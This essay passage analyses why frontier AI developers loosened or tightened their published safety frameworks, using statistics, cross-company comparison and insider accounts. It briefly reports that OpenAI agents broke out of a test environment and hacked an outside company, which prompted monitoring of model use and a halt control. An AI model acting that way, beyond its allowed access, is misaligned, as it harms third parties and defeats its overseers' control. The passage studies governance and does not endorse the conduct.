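| 18 November | *Managing frontier AI risk* | Trains frontier models without live internet access; monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools; requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to the public |

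In November OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, describes a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI most clearly tightened its rules for the period before release. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, whereas the new reviews apply to frontier models from the research stage onwards. But some of the new language is weak. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and it described the ban on live internet access as what it currently believes is responsible. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI has loosened other clauses, including the Critical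 threshold, until it publishes a new framework.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the first question because its evidence was new. The company acknowledged that the breach had shown its safety assumptions to be too weak, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. It also changed more than the breach required, extending monitoring to its employees' everyday use of its models when it could have just repaired the test environment.

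A clause in OpenAI's policy was also about to constrain it, which weakens the contrast with Anthropic. Astra might already be at the Critical level, so OpenAI's own rules probably required part of the apparent tightening anyway. OpenAI chose to comply, which shows that companies don't always loosen a rule when it becomes burdensome.

OpenAI admits that its stricter requirements slow its releases, and it paused some training while it put them in place. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not continue affected work until it met the new standard. Commercial pressure to release quickly would not explain these delays. But a public breach of another company brings pressure for stricter rules from customers, regulators and the press. Accepting delays is therefore better evidence that a company was not just protecting its release schedule than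 that it was moved by learning alone. The restoration question is reversed for OpenAI because its rules became stricter. If it relaxed them once attention moved on, it would look more responsive to scrutiny than to evidence, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

### Should an unbiased learner loosen and tighten equally?

One argument for pressure starts from the long run of weakenings, which make up about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced. It is a basic result in probability that people who learn without bias should not be able to predict which way their beliefs will move next. Anyone who expects to be less worried about a risk after the next test should already be less worried. So, on this argument, if companies' revisions keep going the same way, something other than learning must be causing them.

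For a test with two possible results, the principle is:

P(danger) = P(bad result) × P(danger | bad result) + P(good result) × P(danger | good result)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. She thinks a test has a one-third chance of a bad result, which would raise her estimate to 60%, and a two-thirds chance of a good result, which would lower it to 15%. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 30%, the same as her original estimate.

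Her estimate is twice as likely to fall as to rise, even though the average change is zero. Under the principle, beliefs can't move predictably on average, but they can make many small changes in one direction if rare large changes in the other balance them. A count of weakenings and strengthenings ignores their size, so the two numbers need not be equal even if rules simply followed beliefs. OpenAI's response to the breach might be one of the rare large changes, though a single case can't show that the sizes balance.

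A more basic problem is that a safety limit may not match its drafter's best estimate of where danger begins. A cautious drafter who is unsure of that estimate sets the limit well below it, and can raise the limit as the uncertainty shrinks.

Suppose models become dangerous at some score on a test. A developer's best estimate of that score is 100, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer wants no more than a 5% chance that danger begins below its limit, so it sets the limit at about 67. Research then halves the standard deviation. The best estimate might move either way, but if it stays at 100, the same 5% rule now puts the limit at about 84. Allowing for all the ways the estimate could move, an unbiased developer would loosen its limit about 83% of the time, or 73% if the research reduced the standard deviation by only a quarter. The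 numbers are invented, but the example shows that a large majority of changes can be weakenings without any bias.

Anthropic's policies contain examples of such margins. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Anyone could predict that any change prompted by those tests would lower the level of protection. Anthropic's first policy had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In version 2.0, it decided that the ability, at the level first considered, did not require ASL-3, and reduced the trigger to a checkpoint for further tests.

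This defence only works if uncertainty has fallen, and Anthropic sometimes loosened a margin while admitting that it hadn't. The first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point of danger. Version 2.0 dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. That is a good reason to distrust the number, but greater uncertainty would normally call for a wider margin. Version 3.0 dropped the lower of Anthropic's two AI research thresholds. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached that threshold.

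Greater certainty about a risk also doesn't explain why a company would drop promises about disclosure or outside access, because it gives the company no obvious reason to become less open.

A count of weakened policies also leaves out new commitments. It would exclude most of what OpenAI published in November, even though those additions made the company's practice stricter.

The symmetry argument would be much stronger if someone applied it to forecasts. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to make informal forecasts of how much its models' test results would improve before the next round of testing. If a developer published such forecasts for several years and its models kept turning out more capable than predicted, outsiders would have direct evidence of bias in its beliefs instead of having to infer it from its rules.

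### What only internal records could show

For the May 2025 change, the most useful record would be a security assessment from before 14 May. It would show whether Anthropic met the old standard, and so whether keeping the footnote would have delayed the release. The date Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3, and any plan for stopgaps that executives sent to the board, would help confirm or rule out Greenblatt's suspicion. Drafts could show when someone first proposed the exclusion and whether anyone suggested a narrower one. Even the number of employees who could request access to the weights would show how much the exclusion covered, and Anthropic could publish that number without describing its defences.

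OpenAI's case depends largely on whether staff had proposed the stricter rules before July. If they had, and managers had rejected the rules as too slow, then the breach pressured the company to act on something it already knew. If nobody had thought of the rules, the company probably learned from the breach that it needed them.

Outsiders could not learn everything they want to know from a company's files. Anthropic's records might show that nobody mentioned rivals when approving the new footnote, but they would not show whether the same people would have found the argument for it convincing if they had had another six months to prepare.

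## What does comparing developers reveal?

An outsider can also compare a company with other developers that dealt with the same question in different circumstances. If several developers loosen the same kind of clause at about the same time, they were probably responding to something they had in common. If only one developer changes a clause, soon after an experience the others didn't have, that experience is the more likely explanation.

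OpenAI's stricter rules of August 2026 fit the pattern of a lone change, because they came a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Changes to protection against insiders are harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed its promise of such protection in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published eleven months later, instead raised the security it recommends for models past its misuse thresholds. The new "level 2+" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. A general pressure to relax insider controls would not have produced both changes. Google may have needed little extra work to reach the higher level, since it already secures a very large business.

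When several developers make similar policy changes, the shared cause isn't necessarily commercial. They may have learned the same lesson, so even a clear pattern across the industry doesn't establish their motives.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists have a standard way to separate an event's effect on one company from changes that affect every company. They take the change at a company that experienced the event and subtract the change over the same period at a company that didn't. In this invented example, a strong new rival enters Developer A's main market, while Developer B sells elsewhere.

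| Binding safety commitments (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, which gained a rival | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Developer B, which did not | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| Difference in the changes | | | −8 |

Developer B lost four commitments without gaining a rival, so something other than a new rival was causing losses at both companies. The method therefore attributes only eight of Developer A's twelve losses to its rival.

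That conclusion depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that Developer A would also have lost four commitments if the rival had never appeared. Nobody can observe this, but it is more believable if the two companies had lost commitments at the same pace over several earlier revisions. The assumption fails if something else happened only to Developer A, such as a round of hurried tests, because some of the eight losses would then reflect learning.

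The method also assumes that the event at one company does not affect the other. Suppose Developer B dropped three of its four lost commitments because its managers saw Developer A loosening its policy. The common trend would then be a loss of one commitment, and the rival would have caused Developer A to drop eleven, but the calculation would still give eight.

### Clauses about competitors

Competitor clauses are the clearest example of leading developers making similar changes. Anthropic added its footnote about reckless rivals in October 2024. OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a provision on the same subject to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that September. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its footnote with the rules on delay in version 3.0 of its policy.

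| Developer and date | Trigger | Conditions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this rigorously, judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and acknowledges the change in public | Covers only the capability concerned; safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's |
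| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A publicly available model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards | A governance body must still find the safety case for release adequate; the comparison is one factor among several | Release safeguards for models that accelerate AI research get no such allowance; security need only match that of similar models |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic delays as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or has matched its rivals | Covers only "highly capable" models; the rule for a leader lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

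OpenAI and Google DeepMind can lower their own safety requirements if a rival is careless. Anthropic's new rules start with a weaker requirement, which becomes stricter when rivals are behind or careful.

OpenAI's clause has the tightest conditions of the three. Using it would also leave a public record, whereas Google DeepMind has no duty to announce that a rival's model influenced a release. The clauses also set different limits. If every developer needed only to match the security of similar models, the least careful one could set the level for all of them. OpenAI said it would stay above the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom", although the wording would allow it to stay only slightly above.

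OpenAI can also reach a similar result by a route with fewer conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed a threshold. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this step publicly. A rival's release could therefore make an OpenAI model look acceptable without the company using the clause it announced.

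There is less evidence for Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Zhu quotes only a few changes from each company's framework, and none is a competitor clause, though the frameworks could still contain one. Meta's framework does have a "net new" criterion for catastrophic outcomes, which could have a similar effect because an outcome that a rival's model has already made possible may no longer count as new.

Three leading developers added clauses about rivals within sixteen months of each other, which suggests that their drafters were thinking about competition. The clauses differ, which suggests that no developer simply copied another's text. Google DeepMind had also accepted the underlying argument before OpenAI published its clause. In a February 2025 post about the previous version of its policy, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" in which one company's precautions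 achieve much less if others don't take them. That is a safety argument, but it also suits a company that would rather not bear the burden alone.

### Which developers weakened their commitments most?

If competition drives the revisions, the developers most exposed to it should weaken their frameworks most. The table, calculated from Zhu's counts, shows the commitments each developer weakened, removed or relocated, as a share of those it materially changed and as a share of all commitments in the earlier version. It leaves out a single change that xAI made to a draft in February 2025.

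| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, as share of those changed | Weakened, as share of all earlier commitments | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 57 | 82% | 64% | 22 |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 32 | 94% | 73% | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 27 | 63% | 40% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 23 | 74% | 52% | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 4 | 25% | 2% | 5 |
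| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 60 | 93% | 81% | 26 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 13 | 69% | 23% | 8 |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 24 | 46% | 22% | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 16 | 38% | 15% | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 34 | 71% | 50% | 10 |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 15 | 73% | 65% | 9 |

Zhu reports 74% for Google DeepMind's version 3.0, but Zhu's separate counts of 17 weakenings and 7 strengthenings give 71%. The difference does not affect the comparison.

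OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's version 3.0 stand out, as the competition explanation predicts. But Google DeepMind's share roughly halved in seven months, and Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened. Both companies published those revisions in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's version 3.0, and there is no obvious reason to think the race had eased in between. So an industry-wide race cannot be the whole explanation, and something specific to each company must also matter.

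Part of the difference between companies may come from where each started. Anthropic's earlier versions contained 73 and 69 commitments by Zhu's count, while no other developer's had more than 49, so Anthropic had more to take back. Google DeepMind had already loosened much of its framework in September 2025, so it had less left to loosen in April.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also added "tracked" capability levels, which apply to less severe dangers than its existing thresholds, and tightened its criteria for deciding whether a model past a threshold is acceptable. Version 3.0 had introduced these criteria with "if, for example", which let the company rely on others, and the company removed "for example" in version 3.1. The considerations that feed into the criteria are still only examples, though, and they still include rivals' models.

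These shares can't rank the frameworks by quality, because they count deleting a footnote the same as deleting a commitment to pause. OpenAI's revision had the highest share of weakenings, yet AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described it as "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". AI Lab Watch preferred the new structure and welcomed the attention to risks from misaligned models inside the company.

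### Microsoft and Naver as a rough check

Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, are arguably less exposed to the race to build the most capable models. If that race caused most of the weakening, their revisions should differ from those of other developers. But Microsoft weakened 9 of the 13 commitments it changed and Naver weakened 11 of 15, or 71% overall. This suggests that developers may tend to loosen their policies when they revise them, even without much pressure from the race, perhaps because the first drafts were too ambitious or too detailed to apply.

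Counting each developer once gives a similar result. Across all their traced revisions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have an average share of 70%, and Microsoft and Naver average 71%, so exposure to the race makes little difference on this measure.

The result depends on the measure and on which developers count as exposed to competition. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count, they average 80% and the other four developers average 63%. Microsoft left 27 of its 40 commitments materially unchanged, so it weakened only 23% of its earlier framework, while Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened 81%. Google DeepMind and Meta both weakened a smaller part of their frameworks in April 2026 than Microsoft did in February, and Naver weakened 65% of its own. These comparisons count against a possible defense of the competition explanation, that pressure affects how much a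 company rewrites more than the direction of each edit.

Neither Microsoft nor Naver is a good stand-in for a developer without commercial pressure. Microsoft sells AI models through its cloud business, and Naver has rivals in its own markets. The only public English version of Naver's earlier framework is a summary page, and Zhu found just 17 commitments in it to trace.

The numbers are also small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the combined share would run from 53% to 85% even if the 28 changes were independent, and they aren't, because one decision to shorten a document can alter half a dozen clauses at once. It is more realistic to treat the check as resting on two decisions, one at each company.

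### Other reasons for similar changes

Imitation can spread an edit from one company to another without any common pressure. Developers read each other's policies. The first footnote in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework links to OpenAI's April announcement, which summarises OpenAI's competitor clause. OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for contributing to its revision. Anthropic had hoped that its first policy would set off a "race to the top" that would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards.

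Companies that copy one another's stricter rules can presumably copy looser ones too. But a company needs a reason to copy, so imitation doesn't fully replace learning or commercial pressure as an explanation. The company might think a rival's experience has shown a fault in a rule they share, or it might not want to be the only one still burdened by it.

Laws can also make frameworks converge. Microsoft cited "regulatory obligations" when it moved from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve. Two months later, Google DeepMind replaced its promise to update its framework at least once a year with a promise only to review it that often. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for meeting legal requirements, also calls for an assessment at least every twelve months. All three companies now match the minimum in the EU Code. Alignment with the law explains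 this better than competition does, since an annual review costs such large companies little and a legal minimum gives them an easy number to adopt.

California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which may give a company a less innocent reason to soften a promise before a regulator can enforce it. This explanation works less well for companies that keep two documents. OpenAI, for example, has designated its governance framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the one that California's law requires.

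The Californian law does not explain the competitor clauses either. OpenAI adopted its clause more than eight months before the law took effect, and left it out of the governance framework.

The overall timing also doesn't suggest that the law strongly affected whether developers weakened or strengthened their commitments. According to Zhu, weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before 1 January 2026 and 72% afterwards. The share rose at Anthropic and fell at Google DeepMind.

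Several developers have dropped numbers from their rules, possibly because they learned the same lessons. Anthropic removed its sixfold safety buffer in 2024, and in 2026 it removed its trigger of a fourfold rise in effective compute. Google DeepMind deleted "e.g. 2x" from its AI research threshold. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, and Naver dropped its aims of testing every quarter and whenever performance had risen sixfold. These companies compete in different markets, so they may all have found that the numbers measured danger poorly.

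Naver may have taken its figures from Anthropic, whose first policy had a three-month testing interval as well as the sixfold buffer. If so, two companies that compete little with each other tried similar numbers and dropped both, 21 months apart. That is some evidence that the numbers were the problem, but a company that wants more freedom also benefits from dropping a number, in any market.

xAI's edit may have had a different cause again. Its replacement text refers to "systemic risk acceptance criteria", and OpenAI uses nearly the same phrase in the document it wrote partly for the EU Code. xAI may therefore have lost its number while translating its framework into European legal language. A reader who saw only that four developers had removed numbers would probably look for one cause, when there may have been three.

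Shared advisers and templates are the remaining possibility. OpenAI says that it drew on METR's original proposal for its governance framework and that it consults industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. In November 2024 METR listed the elements common to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, and it later offered a model framework based partly on the EU Code (METR, 2025). Documents like these help explain why frameworks have similar headings, but they explain the loss of commitments less well, because a template mostly shows a company what to include.

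### Why seven developers are not enough

To estimate the effect of competition cleanly, we would need to compare developers that felt competitive pressure with developers that did not. But rivalry between the leading companies affects all of them at once, as do the major laws. When Anthropic releases a stronger model, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both face a stronger rival, so neither can serve as the unaffected Developer B from the example.

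The developers also react to each other's policies, so a comparison can't assume that one company's change has no effect on the others. If Google DeepMind loosened a clause partly because OpenAI had done so, comparing the two would make the pressure on OpenAI look less important than it was.

The policies have too little history to test for parallel trends. Zhu traced only one revision each for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, which is not enough to show how fast their commitments were weakening beforehand. Companies also choose when to revise, and one under pressure may do so earlier. The date of the comparison would then depend on the pressure whose effect it is supposed to measure.

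Seven developers are too few to provide strong statistical evidence of a difference between these groups. Even if Microsoft and Naver had turned out to have the two lowest shares of weakenings, a pair chosen at random would have had the two lowest shares about 5% of the time, because there are 21 possible pairs. No other ranking of the seven could give stronger evidence of a difference.

Another five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have published frameworks without issuing a new version, but they may not work as the missing control group. They may have left their frameworks unchanged because none of their models had come close to a threshold, in which case neither learning nor commercial pressure would have given them much reason to revise.

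## How much can insiders' accounts establish?

People who worked on a revision may know things that outsiders can't learn by comparing texts or companies, such as who proposed a change and how they argued for it. But their jobs, shares, friends and reputations can affect what they remember and what they choose to publish, so outsiders have to assess both the witness and the statement.

| Question | Why it matters |
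|---|---|
| What could the person observe? | Someone who drafted a clause knows more about it than someone who trained models on another team |
| When did they join and leave? | Nobody can witness a decision from before they arrived or after they left |
| What do they gain or risk by speaking? | Shares and a salary encourage praise; a job at a rival or a public following can encourage criticism |
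| Does the statement run against their interest? | People seldom volunteer an embarrassing claim that is false |
| Does a document or a second witness support it? | Independent support makes a mistake or an invention less likely |

It also matters whether an insider is describing a particular revision or the company's general culture. If a former employee reports that managers put products before safety, commercial pressure becomes a more likely cause of everything the company does. But we can't learn from the report which clauses the pressure affected, or whether the company would have kept any of those clauses without it.

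### Karnofsky's account of version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky was unusually well placed to observe Anthropic revising its safety framework. He worked with METR on the idea of such frameworks in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he began pushing for the change that February and led the work on the new policy.

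He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Fortune (2025) reported. A commenter on his post pointed out that he stood to become very rich through his marriage when Anthropic went public, and was astonished that other long replies hadn't mentioned it. Karnofsky presented his views as his own, not Anthropic's, but he was defending his own work at a company his wife helps run.

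Karnofsky's main reason for the revision was that the old policy had design flaws. Anthropic had written it by asking what would make the risks low, without asking what the company could achieve. This worked when a target was hard but reachable. For example, Anthropic made its models much more resistant to jailbreaks, which took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky doubts that the company would have managed this without the policy.

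Staff generally understood the policy's higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would become that capable within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

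He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone while it could not show convincingly that the risk was either low or high, a situation he calls the "grey zone". Governments might see the pause as a false alarm, and some rivals would see it as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also thought the rule was distorting Anthropic's assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track, but he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. When a commenter took this as a sign that Anthropic could not govern itself, he replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives.

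The admission runs against Anthropic's interest, because the company relies on these assessments to justify releasing its models. But Karnofsky also had some reason to emphasise the distortion, since it is one of his main arguments for dropping the pause commitment. His denial is weaker evidence, because he felt the pressure himself and people are poor judges of whether their own reasoning is motivated. Early drafts of the assessments, with staff comments, would be a better test of whether the pressure changed any results.

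Some of his other admissions are harder to explain as advocacy. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and he doesn't believe any leading developer will slow down much because of a policy like this. He also thinks the promises about competitors in version 3.0 have little upside or downside and mainly signal intentions. This supports the earlier suspicion that the promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead would rarely require it to give up much.

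Version 3.0 requires outside review of risk reports only once models become extremely capable. Karnofsky thinks the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier, and says it doesn't partly because the drafters spent their limited time on other things. An outsider comparing the texts could easily have mistaken the late start for a strategic choice.

By his own account, Karnofsky considered commercial costs, even if his underlying concern was safety. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and argues that Anthropic would stop being competitive if it gave business needs almost no weight. He writes that he does not value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks safety rules that are very burdensome and bring little benefit provoke a backlash.

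He also writes that slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure that the rest of the industry would do the same. This suggests that he might have accepted a pause commitment if Anthropic had no rivals, although he would still have disliked its rigidity. His opposition to the pause therefore seems to have depended on both learning and competition.

That is only one person's reasoning, and he did not make the decision alone. He notes that his colleagues give different accounts of what changed, and his own account differs from Anthropic's announcement on the political climate.

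### What his account adds about timing

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* also links version 3.0 to the Pentagon dispute, and Karnofsky's dates help to test that link. If he had been working towards the change for a year, the dispute can't have started it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, has given similar dates. He recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and could see drafts close to the final policy for at least three months before its release. The dispute could still have affected when Anthropic published the policy.

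The post also contains new evidence about Anthropic's May 2025 change to its rule on insiders. Karnofsky writes that people disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was meant to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing model weights. He considers that aim unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having".

This suggests that the deadline mattered and that some of the disagreement was about what the standard meant. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic was briefly out of compliance, as Ryan Greenblatt suspected, because Karnofsky doesn't say which interpretation the company was using before it changed the footnote.

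### What employees had told outsiders

One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can't steer towards the Sirens. Some employees had also told the commenter that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose position had seemed consistent over the years.

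These are a critic's recollections of what other people said, mostly in private. But one exchange was in writing, and in it Evan Hubinger insisted that Anthropic's policy was clear about when the company would pause. He later replied under Karnofsky's post that he had been describing what the policy required at the time, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it.

Thomas's testimony is stronger support because it runs against his own interest. He conceded that many employees had described the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this deserved criticism and included himself among those who had acted poorly. Karnofsky suspected the complaints were partly true, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom and could not recall hearing such promises himself.

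Together these accounts make it very likely that some employees presented the policy as binding. They don't show why Anthropic's leaders later changed it, since an employee in 2023 could have expected a pause and been wrong about what the leaders would do. They are also evidence that not everyone had always understood the commitment to depend on what rivals did.

Semafor quoted a board member as speaking of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the remark may be misattributed. Karnofsky used a similar phrase, "binding ourselves to the mast", in his post on the day of the release, but he was a member of Anthropic's technical staff, and the board that Fortune reported he had once served on was OpenAI's.

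The wording differs slightly, and the brackets show that Semafor altered the quotation, so a board member may have used the same image. Semafor may also have misidentified Karnofsky. Unless someone can name the board member, it's safer not to count the quotation as evidence from a separate witness, because one employee's opinion could otherwise be mistaken for the view of the board that approved the policy.

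### Former OpenAI employees

Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI have criticised the company after leaving. The table shows four of the best-known examples.

| Former employee | Left | Criticism | About a particular revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability | No |
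| Jan Leike, co-leader of the team studying how to control future AI systems | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | No |
| Miles Brundage, senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | October 2024 | Neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready | No |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher | November 2024 | OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" | Yes, the revision of April 2025 |

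All four had left before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so none of them saw the company make the final decision. Adler criticised the revision, but he relied on the published text and had no direct knowledge of why OpenAI had made the changes. He noticed that OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had not included this in its list of changes. He added that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. His experience probably helped him to spot the unlisted change, but anyone could check it.

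Leike could observe more about priorities inside the company. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do", which makes the criticism more credible. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which could be some reason for caution, although he had criticised OpenAI before announcing the move.

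One of Kokotajlo's claims shows how much difference outside confirmation can make. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied this but later confirmed it. However, the test predated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the claim is about whether the companies followed a rule, not why they changed one.

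Brundage's statement is the weakest evidence of commercial pressure. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial, and a company can be unready for advanced AI because the problems are hard. He also said he left partly to be less biased, a reminder that even a fair-minded employee may find it hard to assess an employer.

### Leaked documents and court records

Documents can establish dates and exact wording without relying on anyone's memory. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents with similar provisions and his signature.

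The signature doesn't prove that he had read or understood them. But the documents showed that the terms existed. Former employees had been unable to say so openly because the agreements also required them to keep the terms secret. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

Court cases can produce testimony under oath. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers questioned co-founder Ilya Sutskever about a 2023 memo to the board in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so the memo is partly second-hand. It also predates OpenAI's first safety framework. The memo may affect how much a reader trusts Altman's explanations in general, but it can't show why OpenAI changed particular clauses in 2025.

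Neither the exit agreements nor Sutskever's memo comes close to the internal drafts and assessments that could help to explain a particular revision.

### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the initial training of models, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that the three years included his time at OpenAI.

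He therefore joined Anthropic after it had published version 3.0 and was not there when it dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic released versions 3.3 and 3.4 while he was there, but his reported criticisms are about the race to build AI systems that can improve themselves, not about either version.

Mint reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure increased. He also found the company's safety efforts sincere, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account as relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. His favorable statements weaken his case against Anthropic, so he had little reason to invent them. But he spent only four months on one team, which is not enough to rule out compromises elsewhere in the company.

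Coxon's description of his colleagues is more relevant to motive. In posts translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but want to get to superintelligence first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. This resembles Anthropic's safety argument for not pausing alone. If Coxon is right, many employees sincerely believe that argument, though he considers acting on it an arrogant gamble.

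He also wrote that executives choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports. That counts against the idea that AI companies talk about danger only as marketing, and it means their published reasons may understate how worried they are.

Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported part of Coxon's criticism. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A senior employee has little to gain from such an admission, so it deserves considerable weight as evidence about Anthropic's readiness, though it is not evidence about why the company revised its policy.

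It may be too easy to connect a resignation with a policy revision that soon follows it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before version 3.0 of its safety policy came out, and wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The timing is suggestive, but he did not mention the policy in his public letter, and the dates alone are not enough to treat him as a witness to its revision.

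### Who speaks and who stays silent

Insiders who speak publicly are not a representative sample of a company's staff. People who strongly disagree with a company are more likely to leave, and those who leave are freer to criticise it. Suppose 40 of a company's 200 employees think commercial pressure drove a policy revision, while the other 160 accept the company's explanation that it was acting on what it had learned. If ten of the 40 resign and speak out, and two of the 160 publicly defend the company, the public will hear from five times as many critics as defenders, even though four-fifths of the staff accept the company's explanation.

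Employees who stay have their own reasons to be careful. They often hold shares, which become easier to sell when a company goes public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* reports that Anthropic has been preparing to do so. Coxon left before any of his shares had vested, which would have taken six months. He therefore lacked one obvious financial reason to flatter the company, but he still had some incentive to post, since his posts brought him enormous attention.

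A non-disparagement clause in a contract forbids criticism, even when it is true and contains no secrets. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's when he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth, so his willingness to speak is good evidence that he was sincere. We can infer almost nothing about what others thought from their silence if they signed.

Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic then put a similar promise into version 2.0 of its safety policy.

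Ending non-disparagement clauses doesn't free anyone to publish confidential information. An engineer may be able to call a revision a mistake, but not to quote the meeting in which executives approved it. Outsiders therefore tend to get former employees' opinions about a company's culture when they need the record of a particular decision.

### Whistleblower protection

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they mostly covered illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 has since filled part of this gap.

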